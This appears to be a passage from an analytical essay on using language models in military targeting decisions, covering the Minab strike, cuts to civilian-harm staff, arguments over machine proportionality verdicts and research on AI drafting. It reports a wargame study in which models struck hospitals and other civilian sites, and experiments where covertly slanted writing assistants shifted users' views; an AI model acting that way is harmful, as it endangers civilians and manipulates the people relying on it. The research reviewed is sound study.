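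The lawyer's best chance of catching the error was to notice the date of the imagery, which was seven years old, according to The Decoder's account of a *New York Times* report. The lawyer could then have asked who had looked at the building since, and a new image or a public map would probably have settled the matter. Even a faithful summary of the file could have been wrong, but one that gave only the words "naval facility" and left out the dates would also have removed the last sign of a possible error, leaving the lawyer no reason to ask.

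The lawyer might also have assumed that intelligence analysts had already vetted the target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional and reports that it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A legal adviser can at least ask whether and when analysts vetted the target, and a summary should include the answer.

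### How summaries could protect civilians

A lawyer who relies on a summary may not have time to read the whole file. With fifteen minutes for the forty-page clinic file, a lawyer will skim it and perhaps skip page 31. A model can process every page in that time. Instead of a general summary, the lawyer could ask it for every indication that civilians use the neighbouring buildings, with the date and source of each. The lone report would then be directly relevant to the request, whereas a general summary might treat it as an exception. The model might still miss the report, but the lawyer would have a better chance of learning about it than by skimming.

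The Pentagon has developed tools for a similar purpose. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes two of them, citing an unreleased annual report from the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One is a tool in Maven that gives field commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, meaning the people, buildings and services around a possible target. A defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant that combines the centre's data with AskSage, the Army's AI platform, so that staff can analyse the civilian environment quickly during operations. In one Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent, and several more units have asked for it.

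At that rate, an assessment that used to take 40 hours would take about 70 minutes. This could benefit civilians, because a staff that can't finish an assessment before a strike may go ahead without one. But the figure measures only speed, not whether the faster assessments included the same schools and clinics as the slower ones, how many entries were out of date, or whether any commander chose a different weapon or strike time as a result. It comes from a single exercise, and the organisation that reported it also developed the tool. The benefit would also depend on whether the staff spent the 39 hours saved checking the result or assessing another thirty targets.

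Researchers outside the Pentagon see similar possibilities. Just Security has published a proposal for no-strike lists that update as conditions change, models of the wider harm from attacks on infrastructure that civilians also use, and chatbots that draw on current data about civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record as long as humans remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Some targeting experts propose a simpler check that would have suited the Minab case. Software would compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

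All these tools depend on someone collecting and updating the data, so an assistant that summarised the Minab entry would have described the site as a naval facility.

### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon has been losing its civilian-harm specialists. They watch who enters and leaves a building, estimate how many civilians are nearby and suggest smaller bombs. They also help compile no-strike lists, which include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Bowman reports that the department once had more than 150 of these specialists in Washington and at commands around the world, but about two dozen remained by August 2026. The Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

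Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of his commanders. ProPublica obtained a poll in which the Pentagon offered them three options: a 65 per cent reduction in staff, a small central office or abolition. According to Bowman's programme, all the commanders rejected the cuts and said the specialists helped them do their jobs. Hegseth has long argued that lawyers and officials hamper soldiers with restrictive rules. By the end of August he had not approved a proposal to restore the number of specialists to about 70.

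The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), reported in May that the cuts had left the department at risk of not complying with its policy on civilian harm, a policy that federal law requires. Components of the department had stopped funding a central platform for data on civilian harm, due to enter use in October 2025. The under secretary for policy did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. Without such a platform, the Pentagon finds it harder to learn which kinds of error kill civilians, and developers have fewer past cases to test an AI assistant on.

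The cuts do not fully explain Minab. The database entry was already wrong in 2019, three years before the Pentagon adopted its plan to reduce civilian harm, and it was still wrong in early 2025, when the teams were at their largest. But the specialists might have caught the error in the last weeks before the war, when staff were turning old entries into targets. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's account, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

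*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a sensible use of AI, because a computer can compare the dates on thousands of entries without getting tired. It could have flagged the school's file as seven years old. If CNN's sources are right, though, the targeting platform was already giving such warnings in February, and senior commanders approved the targets anyway.

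## When the model recommends a verdict

A legal adviser could ask the model whether six expected deaths at the clinic would be excessive, instead of asking it for a summary. The adviser would then only have to agree with the model's answer. No public document shows an armed force doing this, so the evidence comes from legal theory, experiments on people, and tests of models in simulated wars and other areas of law.

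### Woodcock's argument against machine verdicts

Woodcock, who warned that software can shape legal reasoning even when it only supplies intelligence, is more categorical about software that recommends an answer on proportionality. The 2024 article calls such systems "not fit for purpose", for these reasons:

1. Whether harm is excessive depends on the particular case, and nobody can settle it in the abstract.
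2. The comparison is qualitative, because no yardstick converts civilian deaths into military advantage.
3. The comparison involves valuing human life, which people can do because they are themselves conscious and mortal.
4. A machine-learning system makes statistical predictions from patterns in past data, which involves none of these things.
5. Its output is therefore a different kind of thing from a proportionality judgment, and commanders who rely on it displace their own legal reasoning.

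Woodcock assumes for the sake of argument that engineers could build such a system, so the objection does not depend on it often being wrong. Woodcock also rejects the question of whether machines might "comply better" with the law than people do, arguing that it treats an algorithm's output as human judgment and the law as concerned only with effects. The law limits harm to civilians partly by demanding a certain quality of decision-making from commanders, which fits the wording of Article 57.

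### Classifiers and models that reason in words

Woodcock's article opens with ChatGPT, but much of its technical case relies on critiques of machine learning from 2018 to 2020. The system Woodcock imagines is a classifier that predicts whether an attack is proportionate. To build one, developers would collect records of thousands of past strikes, label each strike as proportionate or not, and describe it with fixed entries such as the type of target and the number of civilians nearby. The program would learn which combinations of entries go with which label. It might then give the strike on the rocket shed a score of 0.8, meaning it is probably proportionate.

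Woodcock's point about context is a strong objection to such a system. If the classifier had no entry for whether the enemy has a launcher that fits the rockets, that fact could not affect the score, even though it could make a lawful strike unlawful. Adding entries would help only a little, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of entries. A user can add in one sentence that the enemy has no launcher, and a capable model will probably treat this as important, even if nothing in its training resembled this shed and this clinic. The objection that a machine can't take account of the particular case is therefore no longer generally true, but two narrower worries remain. The model learned which facts matter from its training, so the wording of a file may influence it more than the facts do. It also has only the information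 the user supplies, without the commander's knowledge of the campaign.

The point about qualitative judgment applies only partly to a language model, because it answers with a paragraph that discusses both sides, not a score. The model computes that paragraph statistically, but this doesn't mean it multiplied deaths by an exchange rate. As with a drafted opinion, fluent text doesn't show whether the model compared the two sides at all.

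Legal scholars are having a similar argument about courts. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply to scholars and judges who have endorsed asking models to interpret contracts and statutes. They argue that the models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers", which leaves open the possibility that better models could be. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that improvement would not be enough, because even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the kind of reasons that a valid ruling needs.

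If Afrouzi is right, better models would not solve the problem. But the argument counts more against a machine that decides than against one that advises, because a recommendation does not bind a commander the way a judge's ruling binds people. The commander can take a reason from the model's answer, check it against the file and adopt it, whatever process produced it.

Woodcock's point about valuing life applies as fully to language models as to other software. But Woodcock accepts that commanders need not subscribe to any particular ethical framework, so a commander who felt nothing for the patients could presumably still reach a lawful decision. The collateral damage estimate doesn't value life either, and commanders use it routinely. The point therefore supports requiring a person to value the lives at stake, but it does not show that this person must never see a machine's answer.

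The weakest step in Woodcock's argument is the inference that because a machine cannot judge proportionality, its recommendation is unfit to support a human judgment. The inference also requires that people who receive a verdict tend to stop forming their own. That may well be true, but it needs evidence from psychology. Without that evidence, the argument holds for a commander who asks for a yes or no and acts on it, but not for one who treats the answer as an argument to test.

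### How far human experts agree

A defender of machine recommendations can also point out that the human judgment Woodcock wants to protect is unreliable. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this experimentally in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and was asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

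De Wijze and colleagues assessed whether experts converged on similar answers, whether the answers responded to the relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and the officers, unlike the lay people, responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, and that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

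Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could help it find a number that, multiplied by a target's military value, would give the permitted civilian deaths, "but they couldn't". *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the experiment's philosophical implications, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

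The experiment may overstate how often commanders would disagree about real strikes. Suppose one officer would accept at most five deaths to destroy a certain target and another would accept up to fifty. Both would approve a strike expected to kill one person and reject one expected to kill two hundred. They would disagree only about strikes expected to kill between six and fifty people, and the reasonable commander standard tolerates some disagreement there. Real commanders also have a file, a staff and a lawyer, which may reduce disagreement. Even so, a legal limit that trained people place so differently protects civilians less than its wording suggests.

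Other research on human judgment is mixed. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist reports a warning by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the Israeli law professor Amichai Cohen that gut instinct and emotion can bypass careful reasoning in proportionality decisions. Judges in constitutional law also assess proportionality, by asking whether a law restricts a right more than its purpose justifies. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2025) found that professional judges made these assessments rationally, and credited legal training and expertise with reducing bias. The same judges were susceptible to other psychological effects in decisions that did not involve proportionality. Judges usually have more time than a commander, so the finding about proportionality may not extend to targeting.

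Disagreement among experts weakens Woodcock's case in one respect, because it is hard to reject a machine for failing to match a human standard that people don't share. It also makes a machine's verdicts hard to validate, since close cases have no agreed answer to test them against. A model trained on the verdicts of Israeli officers would probably be stricter than one trained on the verdicts of American officers, and no court has said which would be right.

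Using one model everywhere would make verdicts more uniform without resolving the disagreement, because the verdicts would only reflect the views of whoever chose the model's training examples and instructions.

Cohen draws a different lesson from the experiment. Because officers and experts don't agree on a number, Cohen would focus on the process before the decision to attack and on how the armed forces investigate civilian harm afterwards. This argument supports Woodcock's conclusion better than some of Woodcock's own premises do, because if outsiders often can't check whether a verdict was right, much of what they can ask of commanders is that they reach it properly.

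### Using a recommendation as a second opinion

A recommendation is easier to defend if the lawyer sees it only after forming a view. Suppose the adviser on the clinic strike reads the file, concludes that the strike is lawful and writes down why. The adviser then prompts the model for a verdict and reasons. Its verdict is that the harm would be excessive, and its reasons are that an annex describes the rockets as obsolete and that no report mentions a launcher. The adviser had missed the annex. The answer is useful mainly because it points to the annex, which the adviser can check in a minute.

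In that example the model improves a human judgment without replacing it, and Woodcock's argument gives no clear reason to forbid this use. The only lawyer in a small headquarters has nobody else to ask at night. A model can also reread the whole file for every strike, which colleagues rarely have time to do.

A second opinion from a model is valuable only if the model can make different mistakes from the lawyer. Both read the same file, so if it describes a school as a naval facility, both will probably accept that. Their agreement would then make the lawyer more confident without providing any new evidence. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the lawyer something to check. Most of that benefit is lost if the lawyer can rephrase the question until the model agrees.

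### Models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides the most direct public test of how language models choose targets. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations facing an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to missile strikes. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, and split the 90 runs evenly between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

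Drinkall used four measures:

- the number of strikes per run on purely civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps
- the number per run on dual-use sites, such as power stations and railways, which serve both civilians and armed forces
- the average expected civilian deaths per strike on either kind of site
- the deadliest such strike in each run, averaged across runs

Drinkall gave each kind of site a fixed number of expected deaths, calculated by averaging three real attacks from the past decade. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital.

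| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian site | Civilian strikes per run | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilian sites. Strikes on dual-use sites were far more common, at about 15 to 17 per run, and their number did not differ significantly between models. Across all models, the expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The region made little difference to most results.

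The strikes on civilian sites are the most worrying result, because no military advantage justifies deliberately attacking a hospital that only civilians use. They were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations each chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of them. That rate would be appalling in a real campaign, but it does not show the general recklessness that "two thirds of runs" might suggest.

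The rise in tolerated harm is harder to interpret. Since every kind of site had a fixed value, the average could rise only if the models chose deadlier ones more often, such as railway stations instead of bridges. They did not approve more deaths for the same gain. Drinkall also did not measure military advantage, which may have grown as the simulated war became more serious. The results show that the models became more destructive as the conflict went on, but not whether their strikes became less proportionate.

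The study had no human comparison group, and officers given the same list might have escalated too. Half of the 30 options were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models were also playing governments at war. They might behave quite differently if a legal adviser gave them the proportionality rule and asked them to assess one strike.

All three models are old. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini-2.5 in 2025, and Maven's users have since moved to newer ones. No one appears to have publicly repeated the experiment with those models, which might do much better or fail in other ways. The difference between models under identical conditions is a more durable finding. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian sites significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, although GPT-4o was not statistically distinguishable from either. Drinkall concludes that choosing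 a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

### A simulated war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used a language model to repeat an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 American federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should affect the outcome in strict legal terms.

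Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, while human judges showed roughly the opposite pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* notes that this could mean human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the model. A judge moved by a defendant's story may be ignoring the law, or may have noticed that applying it strictly would be unjust.

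The result is fairly encouraging for a commander who wants a consistent adviser. A model that is hard to sway with irrelevant details might also be less affected by a dramatic description of the enemy leader in a target file. But following precedent is less useful in judging strikes, because courts have decided so few cases on proportionality. In place of precedent, a model might give great weight to a military manual or to the template its users supplied.

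Sympathy also plays a different part in reviewing a strike. The defendant's personal story was legally irrelevant to the appeal, whereas the lives of the patients in the clinic are one of the two things the commander must weigh. A model should not change its answer because the file names the patients, but if Provost and Wijenayake are right that harm to children counts for more, it should take into account that they are children. The appeal did not test whether GPT-4o could tell relevant human details from irrelevant ones. It also involved only one case and a model that newer ones have replaced.

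Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support and enhance human judging instead of trying to replicate it. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in an April 2026 lecture Posner still thought models unlikely to replace human judges soon, despite their growing sophistication.

### Newer tests of legal reasoning

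Researchers have tested newer models in other areas of law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents a pilot test built from realistic scenarios that human-rights lawyers and professionals annotated. The test scores the steps of legal reasoning separately and asks for a remedy instead of a verdict. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 across models, and scores on individual tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. Human-rights law is different from the law of targeting, but the wide range of scores is a reason not to trust a model with a whole legal judgment just because it did one part well.

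*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) evaluates the quality of models' reasoning on European Court of Human Rights cases rather than their predictions of the outcome. Three senior law students compared the models' reasoning with the court's, step by step, in 22 cases. A test of proportionality could borrow this approach. In the clinic case, before looking at the verdict, graders could check whether the model's response included the fact that a strike at 03:00 would kill fewer people, a challenge to the source for the twelve-hour deadline and a question about launchers.

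However, the European court provides a reference judgment for every case, while hardly any exist for strikes. Testers would have to ask a panel of experts, who would probably agree on many of the steps but disagree about the close verdicts, as the experts in De Wijze and Statman's experiment did. Such a test could identify models that miss important facts, but it could not establish that a model's answer in a close case was correct.

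### The boat strike and the clinic

In December 2025, within minutes of the launch of GenAI.mil, someone gave the chatbot on the Pentagon's own network a hypothetical about the law of war. A commander orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, two survivors cling to the wreckage, and the commander orders a second missile to kill them. The scenario closely resembled a real American strike then in the news. According to Wilkins, in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike*, the chatbot replied that the order to kill the survivors was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would be required to disobey it.

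The exchange became public as a screenshot on Reddit. A screenshot alone is weak evidence, but a military source with access to the platform told Straight Arrow News that the chatbot had given them a similar answer. Nobody has published how often the chatbot answers this way, or whether it still does.

The answer was correct on the facts in the question. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are not fighting, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. The model only had to recognise the situation and apply a prohibition that probably appeared many times in its training data. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* makes a similar point, that the answer is unsurprising because states draft such rules so that the lowest-ranked combatant can follow them.

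The strike on the rocket shed requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. No treaty or manual specifies whether six deaths are too many when the rockets are bound for a reserve depot, so a model can identify the rule perfectly and still have to make that comparison. The boat-strike answer is therefore good evidence that a model can help with clear prohibitions, but almost no evidence that it can judge proportionality.

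Perfect test scores can mislead when the cases are easy. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports perfect scores for a system that checked statements by fictional states against legal texts, but cautions against making much of them. Most of the unlawful statements declared outright that international law or fundamental rights did not apply. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, the system rated every statement either at most 0.05 or at least 0.88. The test therefore gave no evidence of how it would handle ambiguous statements, the cases "where a compliance tool is the most needed". An armed force could get equally perfect scores if it tested a model only on obvious cases, such as massacres and strikes on empty desert.

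Help with clear prohibitions is still useful, because private soldiers can't usually phone a lawyer, and a chatbot that correctly tells them to refuse an illegal order could save lives. In this case, the chatbot gave an answer that its owner, the Pentagon, probably didn't welcome. But stating a rule when asked is different from following it while pursuing a goal. GenAI.mil was running a version of Gemini when it condemned the second missile, and an earlier or similar Gemini model struck civilian sites in one in six of Drinkall's runs. The versions and instructions may have differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a legal quiz is a poor way to approve a model for planning strikes.

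### What a correct verdict shows about the person who accepts it

Suppose a future model is tested on a thousand old target files and matches the consensus of experienced legal advisers wherever there is one. The commander in the clinic case asks it about the version in which the enemy will fire the rockets at a barracks tonight. The model answers that the strike is lawful, gives sound reasons and adds that no less harmful option is feasible, and the commander approves the strike.

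The model's answer would be good evidence that a reasonable commander could have approved this strike. It would also give the commander some protection if investigators later asked whether the harm was excessive. But it would not show that the commander knew about the barracks, compared the soldiers' lives with the patients', or would have refused if the facts had been different. The commander would have given the same order after reading only the word "lawful" as after studying the file for an hour.

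On questions of fact, a commander can reasonably trust a model with an excellent record, just as people rely on experts. A commander can rely on a weaponeer's estimate of a blast radius because there is a right answer and the weaponeer knows how to find it. This reasoning is less persuasive when the question is whether six deaths are too many, because a record of agreement on easier cases reveals little about the close ones.

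A commander who accepts the model's answer may still have judged the case, since someone who has weighed it properly will often reach the same conclusion as a good adviser, human or not. A mistake by the model would show the difference. If it called the strike lawful in the version where the enemy has no launcher, a commander who had considered what the rockets could do would have a reason to object, but one who had read only the verdict would approve that strike too.

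## When the model drafts the opinion

A legal adviser who asks a model only for a verdict still has to write the opinion, and may have second thoughts while writing it. If the model also writes the opinion, it supplies the reasons, and the adviser may never have to work them out independently.

### Writing as a way of weighing

An opinion on proportionality has to describe the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, and explain why the harm is or is not excessive in relation to the advantage. Suppose the adviser on the clinic strike has skimmed the file and thinks that attacking the rocket shed at 14:00 is lawful. The adviser types "Destroying the rockets would" and considers adding "weaken the enemy", but that is too vague to count as a concrete advantage. The adviser goes back to the file and learns that the rockets are bound for a reserve depot, where the enemy may use them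 in a few weeks. The next sentence has to explain why preventing that is worth six deaths this afternoon. The adviser tries three versions, believes none of them, and phones the staff to ask whether a drone could follow the trucks.

American judges say an opinion "won't write" when this happens. The adviser had the number of deaths and a rough idea of the advantage from the beginning, but could keep both in mind without comparing them until writing a sentence required it.

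Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that lawyers did their most important thinking when they faced a blank page, and that a tool that fills the page in seconds may do that thinking for them. This is a column, not an experiment, and it appears on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software. Its argument also doesn't apply to every lawyer, since some advisers weigh the case thoroughly before they start writing, and advice on fleeting targets is usually spoken. A skilled writer can also produce good reasons for a conclusion reached on bad ones. Writing can help a lawyer discover that a case fails, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

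One recent trial goes against the stronger claim that people who let a model write will understand less. Four Minnesota Law professors gave about 100 law students a sequence of tasks, according to the school's *Research Insights*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on an early draft of the study, gives the details. The students had up to 75 minutes to use five sources to write a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule, some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest unaided. All of them then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI. The researchers had predicted that the students who used Gemini would understand the law less well, but those students did better on the later task.

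However, every student had to write the second memo themselves, and that memo more closely resembles a strike opinion because it applied a rule to particular facts. The trial therefore supports letting a model set out the law of proportionality for an adviser who is new to it, but it did not test letting the model also apply that law to the clinic.

### Notes, files and templates

How much thinking a lawyer skips depends on what the lawyer did before asking for the draft.

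An adviser might read the clinic file and write half a page of notes on the advantage, the harm, the alternatives and the reason for the conclusion. The model then puts the notes into the headquarters' standard format. The adviser still gets most of the benefit of writing, because they have already written the difficult sentence, however roughly. They still have to check that the model has not dropped a caveat or made a hesitant phrase sound certain.

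If the adviser gives the model only the file, the adviser starts by editing the model's draft. Editing directs attention to what the draft says, so the adviser may overlook an alternative that the model left out.

In other cases the adviser or commander has settled the conclusion before the model starts writing. An adviser may have told the commander "yes" over the radio, or the commander may have made it clear that the answer has to be yes, and the model fills in a template that ends with "the strike is lawful". This can be honest if the adviser weighed a fleeting target properly and later has the model write up the adviser's own reasons. If nobody weighed the strike, the same template produces what looks like a record of a judgment that was never made. Drafting the document can't reveal that the strike is unlawful in either case, because the request already contains the conclusion.

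Civilian judges face a similar choice and seem wary of letting AI draft whole opinions. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of the US federal judges surveyed said they had used AI for legal research, but only 1.8 per cent said they had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The low figure might reflect court rules or poor tools as much as principle.

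A large experiment in Pakistan suggests that courts can get much of the benefit without having a model generate entire judgments. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT shifted from generating full texts towards improving and summarising text, which the researchers think is more likely to preserve judicial agency. Districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and this training resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which is some evidence that quality did not suffer. Military strikes lack this check, because the patients in the clinic cannot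 appeal before the attack.

### Two drafts from one file

The clinic case is hardest when the rockets are going to a reserve depot. A model could write either of these invented opinions from the same file.

Draft A:

> The shed contains forty rockets and is a lawful military target. The enemy is expected to move the rockets to a reserve depot within twelve hours, so a strike at 03:00 would probably hit an empty shed. A strike at 14:00 would deny the enemy forty rockets that it could otherwise fire within weeks. The staff expects six civilian deaths in the neighbouring clinic and has selected the smallest warhead that would destroy the shed. This harm is serious but not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so the strike is lawful.

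Draft B:

> A strike at 14:00 is expected to kill six civilians in a working clinic. The rockets are bound for a reserve depot, and nothing in the file indicates that the enemy will fire them in the next few weeks. The report that they will leave within twelve hours comes from a single source. If the report is correct, a drone may be able to follow the trucks so that they can be attacked on an open road. The concrete and direct advantage of striking now is therefore limited, and the strike is unlawful as proposed because six civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to that advantage.

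Neither draft misstates the facts or the law. Each moves from the facts to the conclusion in a single clause, without explaining why six deaths are or are not too many for forty stored rockets. A reader who received only one draft would probably find it convincing.

To choose between them, a reader would need facts that neither draft supplies:

| What the reader needs to know | Answer that favours Draft A | Answer that favours Draft B |
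|---|---|---|
| Does anything confirm the twelve-hour report? | Drivers have been seen preparing the trucks | The source has been wrong before |
| How much do forty rockets matter? | They are half of the enemy's remaining stock | The enemy has four thousand more |
| Can a drone follow the trucks tonight? | No drone is available, or cloud will hide the road | One is already overhead |
| Could aircraft attack the depot later? | It is in a crowded town | It is in open country |
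| Does the estimate of six allow for the rockets exploding? | Yes | No, and the clinic is ten metres away |

A lawyer who asked these questions might find that most of the answers supported the same conclusion, in which case the decision would no longer be close. Otherwise, reasonable commanders could still disagree, and someone would have to decide whether the military advantage was worth the deaths.

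The quality of the writing doesn't help the reader with this. When people wrote every opinion, a clear and well-organised draft was at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the case, because most people struggle to write clearly about something they haven't understood. Someone who believes the strike is unlawful would also find it hard to write Draft A with conviction. A model can produce both drafts in under a minute, and which one it writes may depend on a word in the request.

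### How a draft influences its editor

A lawyer who receives Draft A could notice the missing facts and reject the strike. How likely this is depends on how strongly a draft influences its editor towards the draft's conclusion. The closest experiments studied members of the public using writing assistants that suggest the next words as they type.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards,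 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30 per cent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Haste explains part of this result, since people who finished in less than 160 seconds were influenced most. But those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also wrote differently from the unaided group. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so most participants were not just accepting suggestions to finish quickly.

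Later experiments with 2,582 people found the same effect on weightier subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with a biased assistant, including those who accepted none of its suggestions, moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. The abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* adds two findings that matter for legal drafting. The suggestions influenced people more when they came from the assistant than when they were presented as static text, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

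Legal offices tend to treat editing as the safeguard, assuming that a lawyer who has reworked a draft has taken control of it. These experiments raise the possibility that working on a model's text influences a lawyer more than reading it would. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It reports that suggestions anchored writers to particular framings and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next, although it describes the work as not strictly causal.

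Writing a strike opinion is very different from writing a social media post. The researchers deliberately slanted their assistants, but a military model might have no consistent slant. Their participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, while a judge advocate has legal training and a professional duty. But the assistants offered only a sentence or two at a time, and a model that drafts an opinion supplies the whole argument. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave military lawyers opposing drafts of the same opinion and compared their conclusions, although one using invented files would be cheap to run.

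Research on anchoring, the effect Dorsey feared from casualty cut-off values, is closer to legal practice. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect. People who first considered a high number gave answers about four-fifths of a standard deviation above those of people who first considered a low one. The effect was weak or absent when the number was only in the background. In a 2021 review of legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki concluded that salient numbers also affect damages awards and prison terms. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which both anchoring and framing influenced decisions. It also mentions some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and are motivated to correct it, whereas warnings failed in the writing experiments.

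Nearly all of this evidence concerns numerical anchors. Draft A contains the number six, but its conclusion, "not excessive", is not a quantity that a lawyer can adjust up or down. Martin thinks an AI draft is an especially tempting anchor because it resembles a lawyer's own work. That is plausible, but researchers have mostly not tested this kind of anchor.

The commander also reads the draft, and may take its tone for the adviser's own. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how AI help changes readers' impressions of writers and their beliefs. An adviser who was barely persuaded that the strike was lawful could sign a draft that sounds sure of it, and the commander would have no reason to ask how close the decision was.

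### Gains in quality and speed

Drafting tools also make legal work better and faster, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students at two universities each completed two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The six tasks included writing an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract, and analysing a complaint.

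Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work and, in five of the six tasks, raised productivity by 50 to 130 per cent. o1-preview deepened the analysis, and Vincent did not increase the number of invented facts and sources. These results were clearly better than those of an earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The later trial took place in October and November 2024, according to its registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, so current models probably do better still.

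These gains would be valuable to a legal adviser with eight files to review before morning. If an opinion took half as long to write, the adviser would have time to phone the staff about the drone, and a clearer opinion would help a tired commander understand the alternatives.

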